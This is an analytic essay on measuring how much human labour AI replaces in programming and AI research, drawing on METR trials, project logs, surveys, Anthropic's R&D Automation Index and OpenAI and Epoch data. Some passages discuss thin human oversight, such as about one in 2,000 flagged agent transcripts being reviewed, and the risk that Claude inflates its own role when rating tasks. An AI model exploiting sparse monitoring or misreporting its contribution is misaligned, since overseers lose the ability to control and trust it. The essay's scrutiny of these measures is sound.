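Chen and Stratton's results give a tighter limit for companies. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks and a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. A firm with the largest gain in output and no change in staff would have needed 11% fewer engineers per finished task. If it had also made the largest cut in staff, it would have needed about 23% fewer. This calculation is crude, because it combines the extremes of two separate estimates and counts people instead of hours. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had replaced most of the labour at the average adopting firm by March 2026, though AI could still have been writing most of the code at some of those firms.

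For all employees together, Chen and Stratton estimate an effect very close to zero and rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Yet *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that growth in the number of programmers in the United States has slowed sharply since the release of ChatGPT, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ them doesn't explain it. Both findings could be right. If every firm hired fewer programmers because it expected AI to do more of the work, comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no difference. The slowdown began well before agents could do much programming, so it is poor evidence that agents had taken over the work.

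## Whether hours are saved or moved to directing and checking

Counts of commits and releases don't show how long anyone worked. A developer who merges twice as many pull requests may have saved hours of typing, then spent those hours writing instructions for an agent and reading what it produced. The best way to find out whether AI saves time overall is to randomly assign which tasks a developer may use it for. The tasks with and without AI should then be about equally hard on average, so a clear difference in time is probably due to the AI.

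### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran with tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real bugs and features in open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and that they had worked on for five years on average. They guessed how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though developers could ignore the AI if they didn't expect it to help. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, an agent could not make the work look bigger by padding the code.

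The average time per task was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would take two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI allowed. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts did worse, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they mostly knew which tasks were long and which were short. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

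In effect, the developers overestimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI. A developer who spent 143 minutes on a task with AI and thought it had saved 20% would have put the time without it at 179 minutes, about 49% more than the true figure of 120. Each developer had done around 15 tasks, nearly half of them without AI, which gave them a much better basis for comparison than most people have when they estimate how much time AI saves them.

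METR also recorded the developers' screens and labelled their activity at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, together about 19 of the 143 minutes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

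So in early 2025 the developers' hours had moved to directing and checking AI, and the total had grown slightly. The developers may still have benefited, since some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably prefer 143 easy minutes to 120 hard ones. Measuring the human share in hours would not capture this benefit.

METR's trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of the tools, and its setting was hard for AI. AI slowed the developers more on the tasks they knew best, and they complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers did one complex task. AI instead cut their time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. The two results can both be right, because Google's engineers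 all worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers chose work in their own projects.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
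|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving time, but both new results are also consistent with AI making no difference. METR considers the results unreliable evidence of how much AI helps, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to do half their tasks without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves.

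Some people refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on eight of them and eight hours on each of the other two. Over all ten tasks, it cuts 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

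Developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks would have taken the longest by hand, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

For these reasons, METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. That is likely, but nobody knows how much larger. A developer who holds back a task because they expect AI to do it in a tenth of the time is making the same sort of forecast that was wrong in the first trial. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have become choosier for reasons that have little to do with AI.

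Developers also now often do something else while an agent works, which makes their time harder to measure. If someone starts an agent on one task, spends the next hour on a second task, and records that hour under both, they have logged two hours for one hour of work, and AI looks slower than it was. METR thinks this affected the results less than the refusals did, but it will matter more as people run more agents at once.

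The comparison therefore became weaker just as the tools improved. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with them and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Projects that logged their hours

Several teams have recorded how long they worked with AI and compared it with an estimate of how long they would have needed without it. These projects are far larger than METR's two-hour tasks, and most involved building something new, where AI should help most. But no team repeated the work without AI, so each reported saving depends on an untested estimate.

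*Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) describes six students who built an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The program has about 21,000 lines, not counting tests. The students logged 35.2 hours. A task-by-task estimate for professionals working without AI is 329 hours, which would mean that AI replaced 89% of the labour.

Both the logged hours and the 329-hour estimate are open to doubt. The log comes to less than six hours per student over a whole term, so the students may have left out time spent reading, talking or waiting. If they worked twice as long as they logged, the labour replaced would fall to 79%. To finish in 329 hours, professionals would have to produce 64 finished lines an hour, including planning and testing. That is very fast, so the estimate may be too low for a program of this size, although professionals might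 also have written a shorter program.

The students also rated how far they had relied on AI for each kind of work.

| Activity | AI involvement, as rated by the team |
|---|---|
| Writing code and tests | About 95% |
| Documentation | About 85% |
| Debugging | About 80% |
| Working out requirements | About 70% |
| Designing the program's own prompts | About 40% |
| Architecture (how the parts fit together) | About 20% |

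The students spent 52% of their time on the proposal and on framing the problem, and 11% on the phase called "build-and-test". In the estimate for professionals without AI, those shares are 51% and 8%. By these numbers, AI cut the time spent on every phase, design as well as building, by between 77% and 94% and hardly changed how the time was divided.

The oddest case is the design phase, which shrank by 78% although the team considered architecture mostly its own work. The phase may have included a lot besides architecture, or the estimate may be too high. Or people may have made most of the design decisions, but much faster because AI set out the options. The ratings don't measure hours, so they can't show which explanation is right.

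Neves and colleagues first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI, then corrected two mistakes and lowered the figure to 9.9. They had priced the AI by multiplying the number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers often charge, by a published rate. But their coding agent came with a flat monthly subscription, so extra tokens cost them nothing. They had also assumed that professionals doing the work without AI would earn wages typical of Brazil's biggest cities, roughly 85% above those in the region where the students worked. With local wages, the cost without AI fell from $5,678 to $3,005.

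Nearly all of the correction comes from the wages. Dividing $5,678 by 19.4 gives an original cost with AI of about $293, close to the corrected $304. Changing only the wages would have lowered the cost ratio to about 10.3. Neither mistake affected the ratio of hours, which is about 9.3 in both versions. This is a good reason to report hours before converting them into money.

The second project is KAYROS, a program that plans delivery routes when travel times change over the day. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) report in *KAYROS* that the lead author, Florian Rascoussier, worked on it for more than 100 hours in about 14 days, up to its first public release. The AI models, chiefly Claude Fable 5, processed about 2.5 billion tokens, which cost over $4,000. The agent did much of the programming, debugging and first drafting, and ran the experiments. Rascoussier chose the algorithms,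 decided what to claim, and reviewed the work before release.

Rascoussier had expected the project to take more than two years of postdoctoral work. If two years means 3,840 hours, at 160 a month, AI replaced 97% of the labour. According to the report, the estimate is one person's judgment, and Rascoussier was unusually well prepared, with more than twenty experimental code repositories and nearly 3,000 research notes for the agent to use.

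The result depends on whether those preparations count. If they took 1,000 hours and would have been necessary with or without AI, the whole project would have taken 1,100 hours with AI and 4,840 without it, so AI would have replaced 77% of the labour. Counting the preparations raises the human contribution from 3% of the original labour to 23%, although Rascoussier's two weeks are the same in both calculations.

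*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* estimates that reproducing three sets of experiments took about 12, 6 and 10 hours with AI, and would have taken about 70, 25 and 60 hours by hand. The by-hand estimates were made from memory. The table shows how the results for all three projects change if those estimates are too high. The 49% is the size of the error in METR's first trial.

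| Project | Hours with AI | Estimated hours without AI | Labour replaced | If the estimate is 49% too high | If the estimate is three times the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student team | 35 | 329 | 89% | 84% | 68% |
| KAYROS | 100 | 3,840 | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| FABRIC | 28 | 155 | 82% | 73% | 46% |

The claimed savings are so large that an error the size of the one that hid a slowdown in METR's trial would make little difference. A much bigger error could erase them, and one is quite possible because the length of a two-year project is harder to guess than that of a two-hour task. Even so, all three projects probably replaced a good deal of labour.

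It is less clear whether they saved anyone time. KAYROS had been on Rascoussier's list for years, and without AI it might have stayed there. If so, nobody would have worked the 3,840 hours, and the effect of AI was that Rascoussier spent two weeks working more than seven hours a day on a project that had been out of reach.

### What people did during the remaining hours

The FABRIC researchers gave their agent about 33 prompts in 28 hours. Even if each prompt took ten minutes to write, they would have spent more than 22 hours on other things, such as reviewing code and fixing errors.

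Some of those errors needed an expert to catch them. In the genomics experiments, the agent first ran analyses on reduced data, which gave statistically meaningless results. It also chose unsuitable statistical tests, and a biologist had to tell it what order to run the original scripts in because it couldn't work that out. The researchers conclude that AI moved their time "from mechanical work toward judgment", and that several of the errors would probably have gone unnoticed without an expert.

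The students found that directing an agent carefully saved work later. Features they requested in conversation needed more rework than features with a written specification, because the agent filled gaps in the request with plausible but often wrong assumptions. In long sessions, the agent also lost track of earlier context without warning and had to reread files.

Checking KAYROS was partly automatic. An independent program recalculates the length of every route, so a person doesn't have to trust the agent's arithmetic. Checking that no better route exists is much harder. The team published some false claims of this kind and had to withdraw them and repair the solver. The 100 hours don't cover the later rounds of experiments, so they may understate the human work it took to get results that held up.

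### Scientists' working weeks

Surveys of scientists cover many more people than these projects, though in less detail. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. They reported that it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and spends all seven saved hours on more research, they do work that would have taken 47 hours without AI, so AI has replaced about 15% of the labour without shortening the week.

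Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures imply that checking takes, on average, at least about 16% of the time saved. For someone who saves seven hours, that is at least 1.1 hours, which leaves less than six hours unless the scientists had already subtracted checking time.

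About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited participants through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users.

OpenAI's study of its own users, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), reports larger savings. It analyzed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT. In a survey, 251 of them estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That would mean AI replaces about 47% of the labour, three times the figure from the other survey.

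The two estimates may not conflict. OpenAI's figure is an average over eight kinds of research work, while the seven hours are the total saved in a week. If a scientist spends about eight hours a week on work that would take 15 hours without AI, both are true. But OpenAI's participants had applied for more access to AI and then chosen to answer a survey about it, so they were likely to be enthusiasts. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville makes this point in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, and adds that people are poor judges of their own productivity.

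The messages themselves are better evidence of what scientists did. After about a third of their requests, the scientists' next scientific message in the conversation asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Only 0.4% of messages asked AI to carry out a piece of research from start to finish.

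The share of answers that scientists check could be higher or lower than this third. Someone who reads an answer carefully, runs the code or looks up a reference may never write another message about it, while someone else may ask for a shorter version without checking anything. The study also counts messages, not time, and a follow-up can take ten seconds or come after an afternoon in the library. In the survey, about 45% said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited how useful AI was to them, according to 许.

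### Who decides and who carries out

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and an agent divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by some 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

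On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. They have handed over most of the execution, but they can still make as many execution decisions as planning decisions. In a session with ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, for example, a person would make seven planning decisions and eight execution decisions, or 30% of the total. Claude makes nearly a third of the planning decisions, which is more than one might expect from the common description of agents as tools that only follow orders.

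A typical session has about four exchanges. After each prompt, Claude takes around ten actions and writes about 2,400 words. At 240 words a minute, reading all of it would take ten minutes per prompt, or 40 minutes per session. Most people surely skim or skip much of it, and the time they spend checking depends heavily on how much they skip.

Claude took about five actions per prompt for people it rated as novices in the subject and 12 for those it rated as experts, and it wrote about five times as much for the experts. Sessions with novices succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill and above. An expert's hour of directing therefore seems to produce more than a novice's. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well may make the person look more expert than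 they are.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Some debugging may have disappeared because newer models made fewer mistakes, but the total amount could still have grown. If the number of sessions doubled, 19% of the new total would be more than 33% of the old one. Anthropic's analysis also leaves out sessions in which Claude runs without a person present, which are a substantial part of its use. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so the 70% and 20% figures probably overstate their share of decisions across all work done with Claude Code.

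### Hours that moved and hours that disappeared

Some labour seems to have disappeared. The 28 hours spent on the FABRIC project include reviewing the agent's code, correcting it and prompting it again. The researchers estimated that the work would have taken more than five times as long by hand. If directing and checking had used up all the time AI saved, the work would have taken only about 28 hours by hand, and their estimate would be more than five times the true figure. Most of the labour saved was routine, such as installing software, resolving package conflicts, writing scripts and drawing figures.

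Other hours may have moved to people whose time nobody counted. METR's first trial included the time developers spent on changes after a review, but not the reviewer's time. If reviews take longer once a firm adopts agents, as Chen and Stratton found, some of the time a developer saves becomes extra work for a colleague. A survey of how much time scientists say they save would also miss the hours referees spend on the additional papers.

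People can usually say roughly how long they worked, especially if they keep a log, but their estimates of how long they would have worked without AI are much less reliable. These estimates get worse as people stop working without AI, because their memories of how long things used to take get older and cover fewer of the tasks they now do.

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean that AI had replaced two thirds of the labour. Participants estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which used tools from that period, measured a slowdown, though with different people and on a narrower kind of work.

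METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects its staff had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind. Knowing about that gap may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to correct too far, and a survey can't show which.

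## How much AI research is now led by AI

Estimates of the time AI saves depend on imagining how long the work would have taken without it. Another way to measure the human share is to list the tasks people do now and judge whether a person or AI leads each one. Anthropic made the most direct attempt at this in September 2026 with its R&D Automation Index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

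*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the figures days after Amodei called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. A steep rise supports Amodei's argument and makes Claude look capable, so outside checks matter. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and verify such figures, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

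### The task list and the six levels

The scale behind the index comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but it is too vague to track AI research. For example, it lists "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as a task for computer scientists, which could cover nearly everything they do.

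Epoch wrote its own list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analyzing results, and communicating them. Its researchers split a task in two if AI might automate the parts at very different times. They divided tasks especially finely where the work calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste.

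They then rated each task from 0 to 5. The table applies their scale to one job, repairing a data pipeline (a chain of programs that collects and cleans data) that failed overnight.

| Level | AI's role | Repairing the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer finds and fixes the fault without AI |
| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the repair, and the engineer drives the work and reviews everything |
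| AL3 | Collaborates | AI searches the logs and writes most of the fix, and the engineer directs it closely and makes the decisions |
| AL4 | Leads | The engineer reports the failure, AI finds the cause and repairs it, and the engineer supervises and approves |
| AL5 | Works autonomously | AI notices the failure and restores the pipeline without the engineer |

At AL3 the engineer decides what to try next, and at AL4 the AI does. The two can be hard to tell apart. If an engineer reports a failure and adds "I suspect last night's update", the conversation otherwise looks like AL4, but the engineer has given the AI a large part of the answer.

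Sources also define the top level slightly differently. Epoch allows "little or no human involvement" at level 5, while IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes AL5 as work that needs no human. A repair system that an engineer glances at once a month could reach level 5 under Epoch's definition but only AL4 under the stricter one.

Epoch's researchers call their ratings quite subjective. They also warn that a list based on human work could miss what matters if AI systems do research differently. For example, an AI may not need to write a memo summarizing its findings if it can share them with other AIs another way.

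### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic used Epoch's levels but built a much longer task list from its own records. In each week of July 2026, it randomly sampled 20% of its staff. Claude searched their work logs, Slack messages and other documents and found about 15,000 tasks. The tasks fall into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The finest level has 378 categories, with an average of about 40 tasks each.

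Anthropic then froze the list so that later changes in the mix of work would not move the index, though a frozen list has its own bias. To rate a category, one Claude model investigates how staff do that kind of task and what AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigns the level.

The random sample is a strength because it prevented enthusiasts among Anthropic's staff from filling the list with their best examples. In METR's second trial, by contrast, developers chose which tasks to submit.

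But Claude can only find work that left a written trace. A researcher might spend an afternoon thinking about why a result looks odd, then mention the answer to a colleague at lunch. That may be the most important work of the week, but it would be missing from the list of tasks. If a fifth of all work left no trace and people led all of it, AI's share would fall from 26% to about 21%. A sample covering a single month can also miss rare tasks, such as choosing the design of the next large model.

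The share of work led by AI also depends on how the categories are weighted. Suppose one category contains 90 routine repairs, all led by AI, and another contains 10 decisions about research direction, all led by people. AI leads 50% of the work if the two categories count equally, 90% if all tasks count equally, and perhaps much less than 50% if tasks are weighted by importance.

The February figure must have been reconstructed later, because the task list did not exist until July. It is harder to find out how someone repaired a pipeline in February than how they do it now, especially if they no longer remember or the records are thin. Tasks that were new in July also have no February version to rate. Still, moderate errors in the February figure could not explain such a large rise. If the true figure had been 5% instead of under 1%, AI's share would still have grown fivefold.

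### What the ratings show

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4 and none was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3, and less than 10% was at the levels where AI only assists or does less.

An agent can run for hours without anyone watching and still be doing AL4 work, as long as a person asked for the result and approves it at the end. The company can therefore have no AL5 work even though about 30,000 agents were active at once on a single internal platform in August, according to 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

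The jump from under 1% to 26% makes the change look more sudden than it probably was, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If task levels follow a bell curve and the judge rounds each one to the nearest level, the August results fit an average of about 3.2. Assuming the same spread, a February share of 1% fits an average of about 2.3. The typical task would then have moved up slightly less than one level, from assistance to collaboration.

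Another rise of the same size would take the share at AL4 or above to about 85%. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since the last steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. It shows that the index can rise sharply when many tasks are just below AL4, and that its growth would slow once most of them had reached that level, even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

### Why people do not do the other 74%

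Subtracting 26% from 100% doesn't give the human share of the work, because AI does large parts of the AL3 tasks and people still supervise the AL4 tasks. Converting the levels into effort requires knowing how much human time remains at each level, which the index doesn't measure. The table uses two sets of guesses for that time, with AL3 at 65% of tasks.

| Level | Share of tasks | Human time left, low guess | Human time left, high guess |
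|---|---|---|---|
| AL4 | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| AL3 | 65% | 30% | 70% |
| AL2 or below | 9% | 70% | 95% |
| All tasks | 100% | 27% | 61% |

Here "human time left" is given as a percentage of the hours the same tasks would take without AI. Both sets of guesses are compatible with Anthropic's results, but AI has replaced 73% of the labour under one and only 39% under the other. Both figures are below 74% because the subtraction counts every AL3 task as done entirely by a person.

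The table is also based on the assumption that every task would take the same time without AI. Measured in hours, AI leads about 10% of the work if the tasks it leads would take one hour each and the others three, and 51% if those times are reversed.

Supervision can also mean very different amounts of work. At AL4, an engineer might spend an hour testing a repair or approve it after reading two lines. According to Anthropic figures reported by IT之家, automated systems that monitor agents for dangerous behavior flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. This monitoring is separate from an engineer's review of a task, but it shows that people can be said to supervise a system when they see almost nothing directly.

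Measuring by computing power would give yet another result. In one week of July 2026, safety research accounted for 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D, but 12% of what it used for AI R&D led by AI, according to 박. Measured by computing power, AI therefore led twice as large a share of safety research as of AI R&D overall. If AI led 20% of all AI R&D, for example, it led 40% of safety research. A single company-wide figure can hide differences this large between kinds of research.

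### How reliable the ratings are

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with ratings by its employees. Claude and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees chose the same level only 35% of the time.

Agreement within one level is a weak test on a scale like this. If nearly all the tasks were at AL2, AL3 or AL4, a judge who rated every task AL3 without looking would pass almost every time. The headline figure also depends on whether tasks are rated AL3 or AL4, so a one-level mistake can change it.

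The 59% figure is more informative. Claude agrees with employees more often than they agree with each other, which can happen if their ratings scatter around a common answer and Claude usually gives that answer.

However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose that for every task, 59% of employees would choose the same level as Claude. Two employees picked at random would then both choose that level about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59). If another 38% of employees are one level away from Claude, split evenly above and below, pairs would also agree on one of those two levels about 7% of the time, for a total of about 42%. The total would be higher if agreement with Claude varied from task to task.

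The 35% figure could be due to chance if there were few ratings. The two comparisons may also have covered different tasks, or Claude may have been compared with the employees who knew the work best. In any of these cases, the difference between 59% and 35% would not prove that Claude rates tasks better than people do.

The error in the 26% estimate for AL4 depends more on the direction of the disagreements between Claude and staff than on their number. Their ratings differed by one level 38% of the time. Assuming disagreements were equally common at each level, if Claude's rating was too high in every such case, about 10 of the 26 points at AL4 belong at AL3, and the true AL4 share is 16%. If it was always too low, about 24 points at AL3 belong at AL4, and the true share is 50%. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but an agreement rate alone can't rule them out. Even at 16%, the rise since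 February would be large.

The bigger concern is that Claude does every step, from finding the tasks to describing how people do them and rating them. Staff can correct its ratings, but only for tasks it found. The evidence may also favor the AI, because an agent's log records every file it opened, while a person's half hour of thought may leave only a one-line message. If the Claude model that investigates a task misses that half hour, the judge will too.

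Employees can also make the same mistakes as the judge. Anthropic's staff could be as wrong about who led their work as the developers in METR's first trial were about whether AI saved them time. Their agreement with the judge would show that they read the scale in roughly the same way, but not that the scale accurately measures how the work was divided.

According to 박's account of the index, outsiders would need a common method across companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. The check would be fairly easy. If models from OpenAI and Google rated the same tasks from the same evidence and found about the same share at AL4, it would be much less likely that Claude had inflated its own role. Those models would still be rating a list that Claude wrote, so someone would also have to follow a few employees for a week to see which tasks it left out.

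### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at researchers' requests. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each request and estimate how long the task would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

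The results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they probably cover routine engineering better than research judgment. Researchers can test a repaired program by running it, but they may need months to find out whether an experiment was a good idea.

According to the November report, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The share that needed a person fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

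As a rough illustration, suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, spend 15 minutes per task on instructions and checking, and redo all the failures by hand. They would spend 256 hours in March and 187 in October, compared with 300 without agents, so AI would have replaced 15% of the labour in March and 38% in October. The October figure would be higher if the failed attempts were partly usable, and lower if they took a long time to diagnose.

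The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen gives rates for two kinds of task, checks on training runs (79%) and complex inference coding (25%). If agents did only these, a 46% average would mean that 39% of their tasks were checks on training runs. Raising that share to half would lift the average to 52%, even if the agents did not improve.

Longer tasks are harder for an agent to finish unaided. If a six-hour task is like two three-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has a 46% chance of finishing each one unaided, it will finish both unaided only 21% of the time. Liang's model describes this compounding, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that people stepped in on most of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. However, an agent that has done the first half well may be more likely than average to do the second half well too.

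OpenAI also applied Epoch's task list, but to the tokens its agents produced. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction.

The token count doesn't show who does the planning. A plan might take 500 tokens and the code that carries it out 100,000. Even if an agent made every plan, planning would be only about 0.5% of its output. OpenAI says elsewhere in its report that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, which is better evidence than the token count.

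Spending has grown quickly too. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. If an employee costs $1,500 a day, AI accounts for about 29% of the combined cost of employee and AI for the median member, and 82% for the top tenth. This use probably costs OpenAI less than list price. The research organization also includes managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median user may not run experiments.

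The report's most persuasive sign of a falling human share may be a small one, a drop in new posts in an internal channel where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for help with technical problems. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams also saw fewer people come to their office hours, and one stopped holding them to spend the time on other improvements. People used to answer those questions, so AI seems to have replaced some human labour, and this evidence doesn't rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken.

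### Epoch's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work, and AI failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

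A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the job. If a research article meets 13 of 20 criteria, the seven failures might be formatting errors that take ten minutes to fix, or they might include a wrong conclusion, in which case an editor might save time by starting again. The score would measure human effort only if Epoch also timed how long its staff needed to bring each result up to standard.

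Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

This is useful evidence that models at the top of the benchmarks cannot yet replace a skilled employee. But it covers only 11 tasks, all from an organization that publishes research about AI, where clear writing and good charts matter a great deal. An AI company needs far more programming, which is what agents do best.

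The result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because an agent whose work falls short of the employee standard can still lead a task at AL4, where a person is there to correct the work.

### Why the figures have no common scale

| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Which tasks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | AI R&D work, sorted by who leads it | Work that staff did in July 2026 |
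| OpenAI, 46% | Attempts that agents completed unaided | Two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| OpenAI, 76% | Combined working time of people and agents | Everything the research organization did |
| Epoch AI, 65% | Points on a grading rubric | 11 tasks that Epoch chose |

The same task can count differently in every row. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to analyze an experiment and write up the results, which would take a person three hours. The agent works for two hours and does the job well, except that it swaps the labels on the main chart. The researcher spends ten minutes reading the draft and points out the mistake in one sentence, and the agent corrects it.

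AI led the task under Anthropic's levels but did not complete it unaided under OpenAI's stricter measure. The agent accounts for 92% of the working time. The first draft might earn nine out of ten points on a rubric like Epoch's and still fall below the employee standard, because its labels are swapped and nobody could publish it that way.

These figures cannot be converted into one another, because each measure leaves out details that the conversion requires. Converting OpenAI's 46% into a share at AL4, for example, would require knowing how many of the other 54% of attempts needed only a sentence of correction, and how much work researchers never gave to an agent. If agents received only half of the two- to four-hour tasks, 46% of attempts would be 23% of all such tasks.

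The figures also don't show that Anthropic has handed less of its research over to AI than OpenAI has. To make that comparison, the companies would have to rate the same kinds of task by the same rules, ideally with the same judge. Changes within one company's series are easier to interpret. Both series rose steeply between early 2026 and the autumn, and because the companies' methods have different weaknesses, the rise is unlikely to be an artifact of either one.

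None of these measures shows whether the research is moving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question directly, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

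## Whether faster progress confirms a smaller human share

The speed of progress is a check on claims about the human share. By Amdahl's law, if people are left with a fifth of the work and the rest takes no time, a team can produce up to five times as much in the same hours. If a team reports that AI does 80% of its work but its output has only doubled, the AI's part may take longer than the team assumes, or people may be spending the saved time on things of little value. The team may also be waiting for something that AI doesn't speed up, such as experiments.

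### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much faster a research team progresses on a fixed budget when AI takes over some of its tasks. (He is not the Charles Jones of the "weak links" model.) The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI does, how much more work it does per dollar than a person would, and how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back everything else (the strength of bottlenecks).

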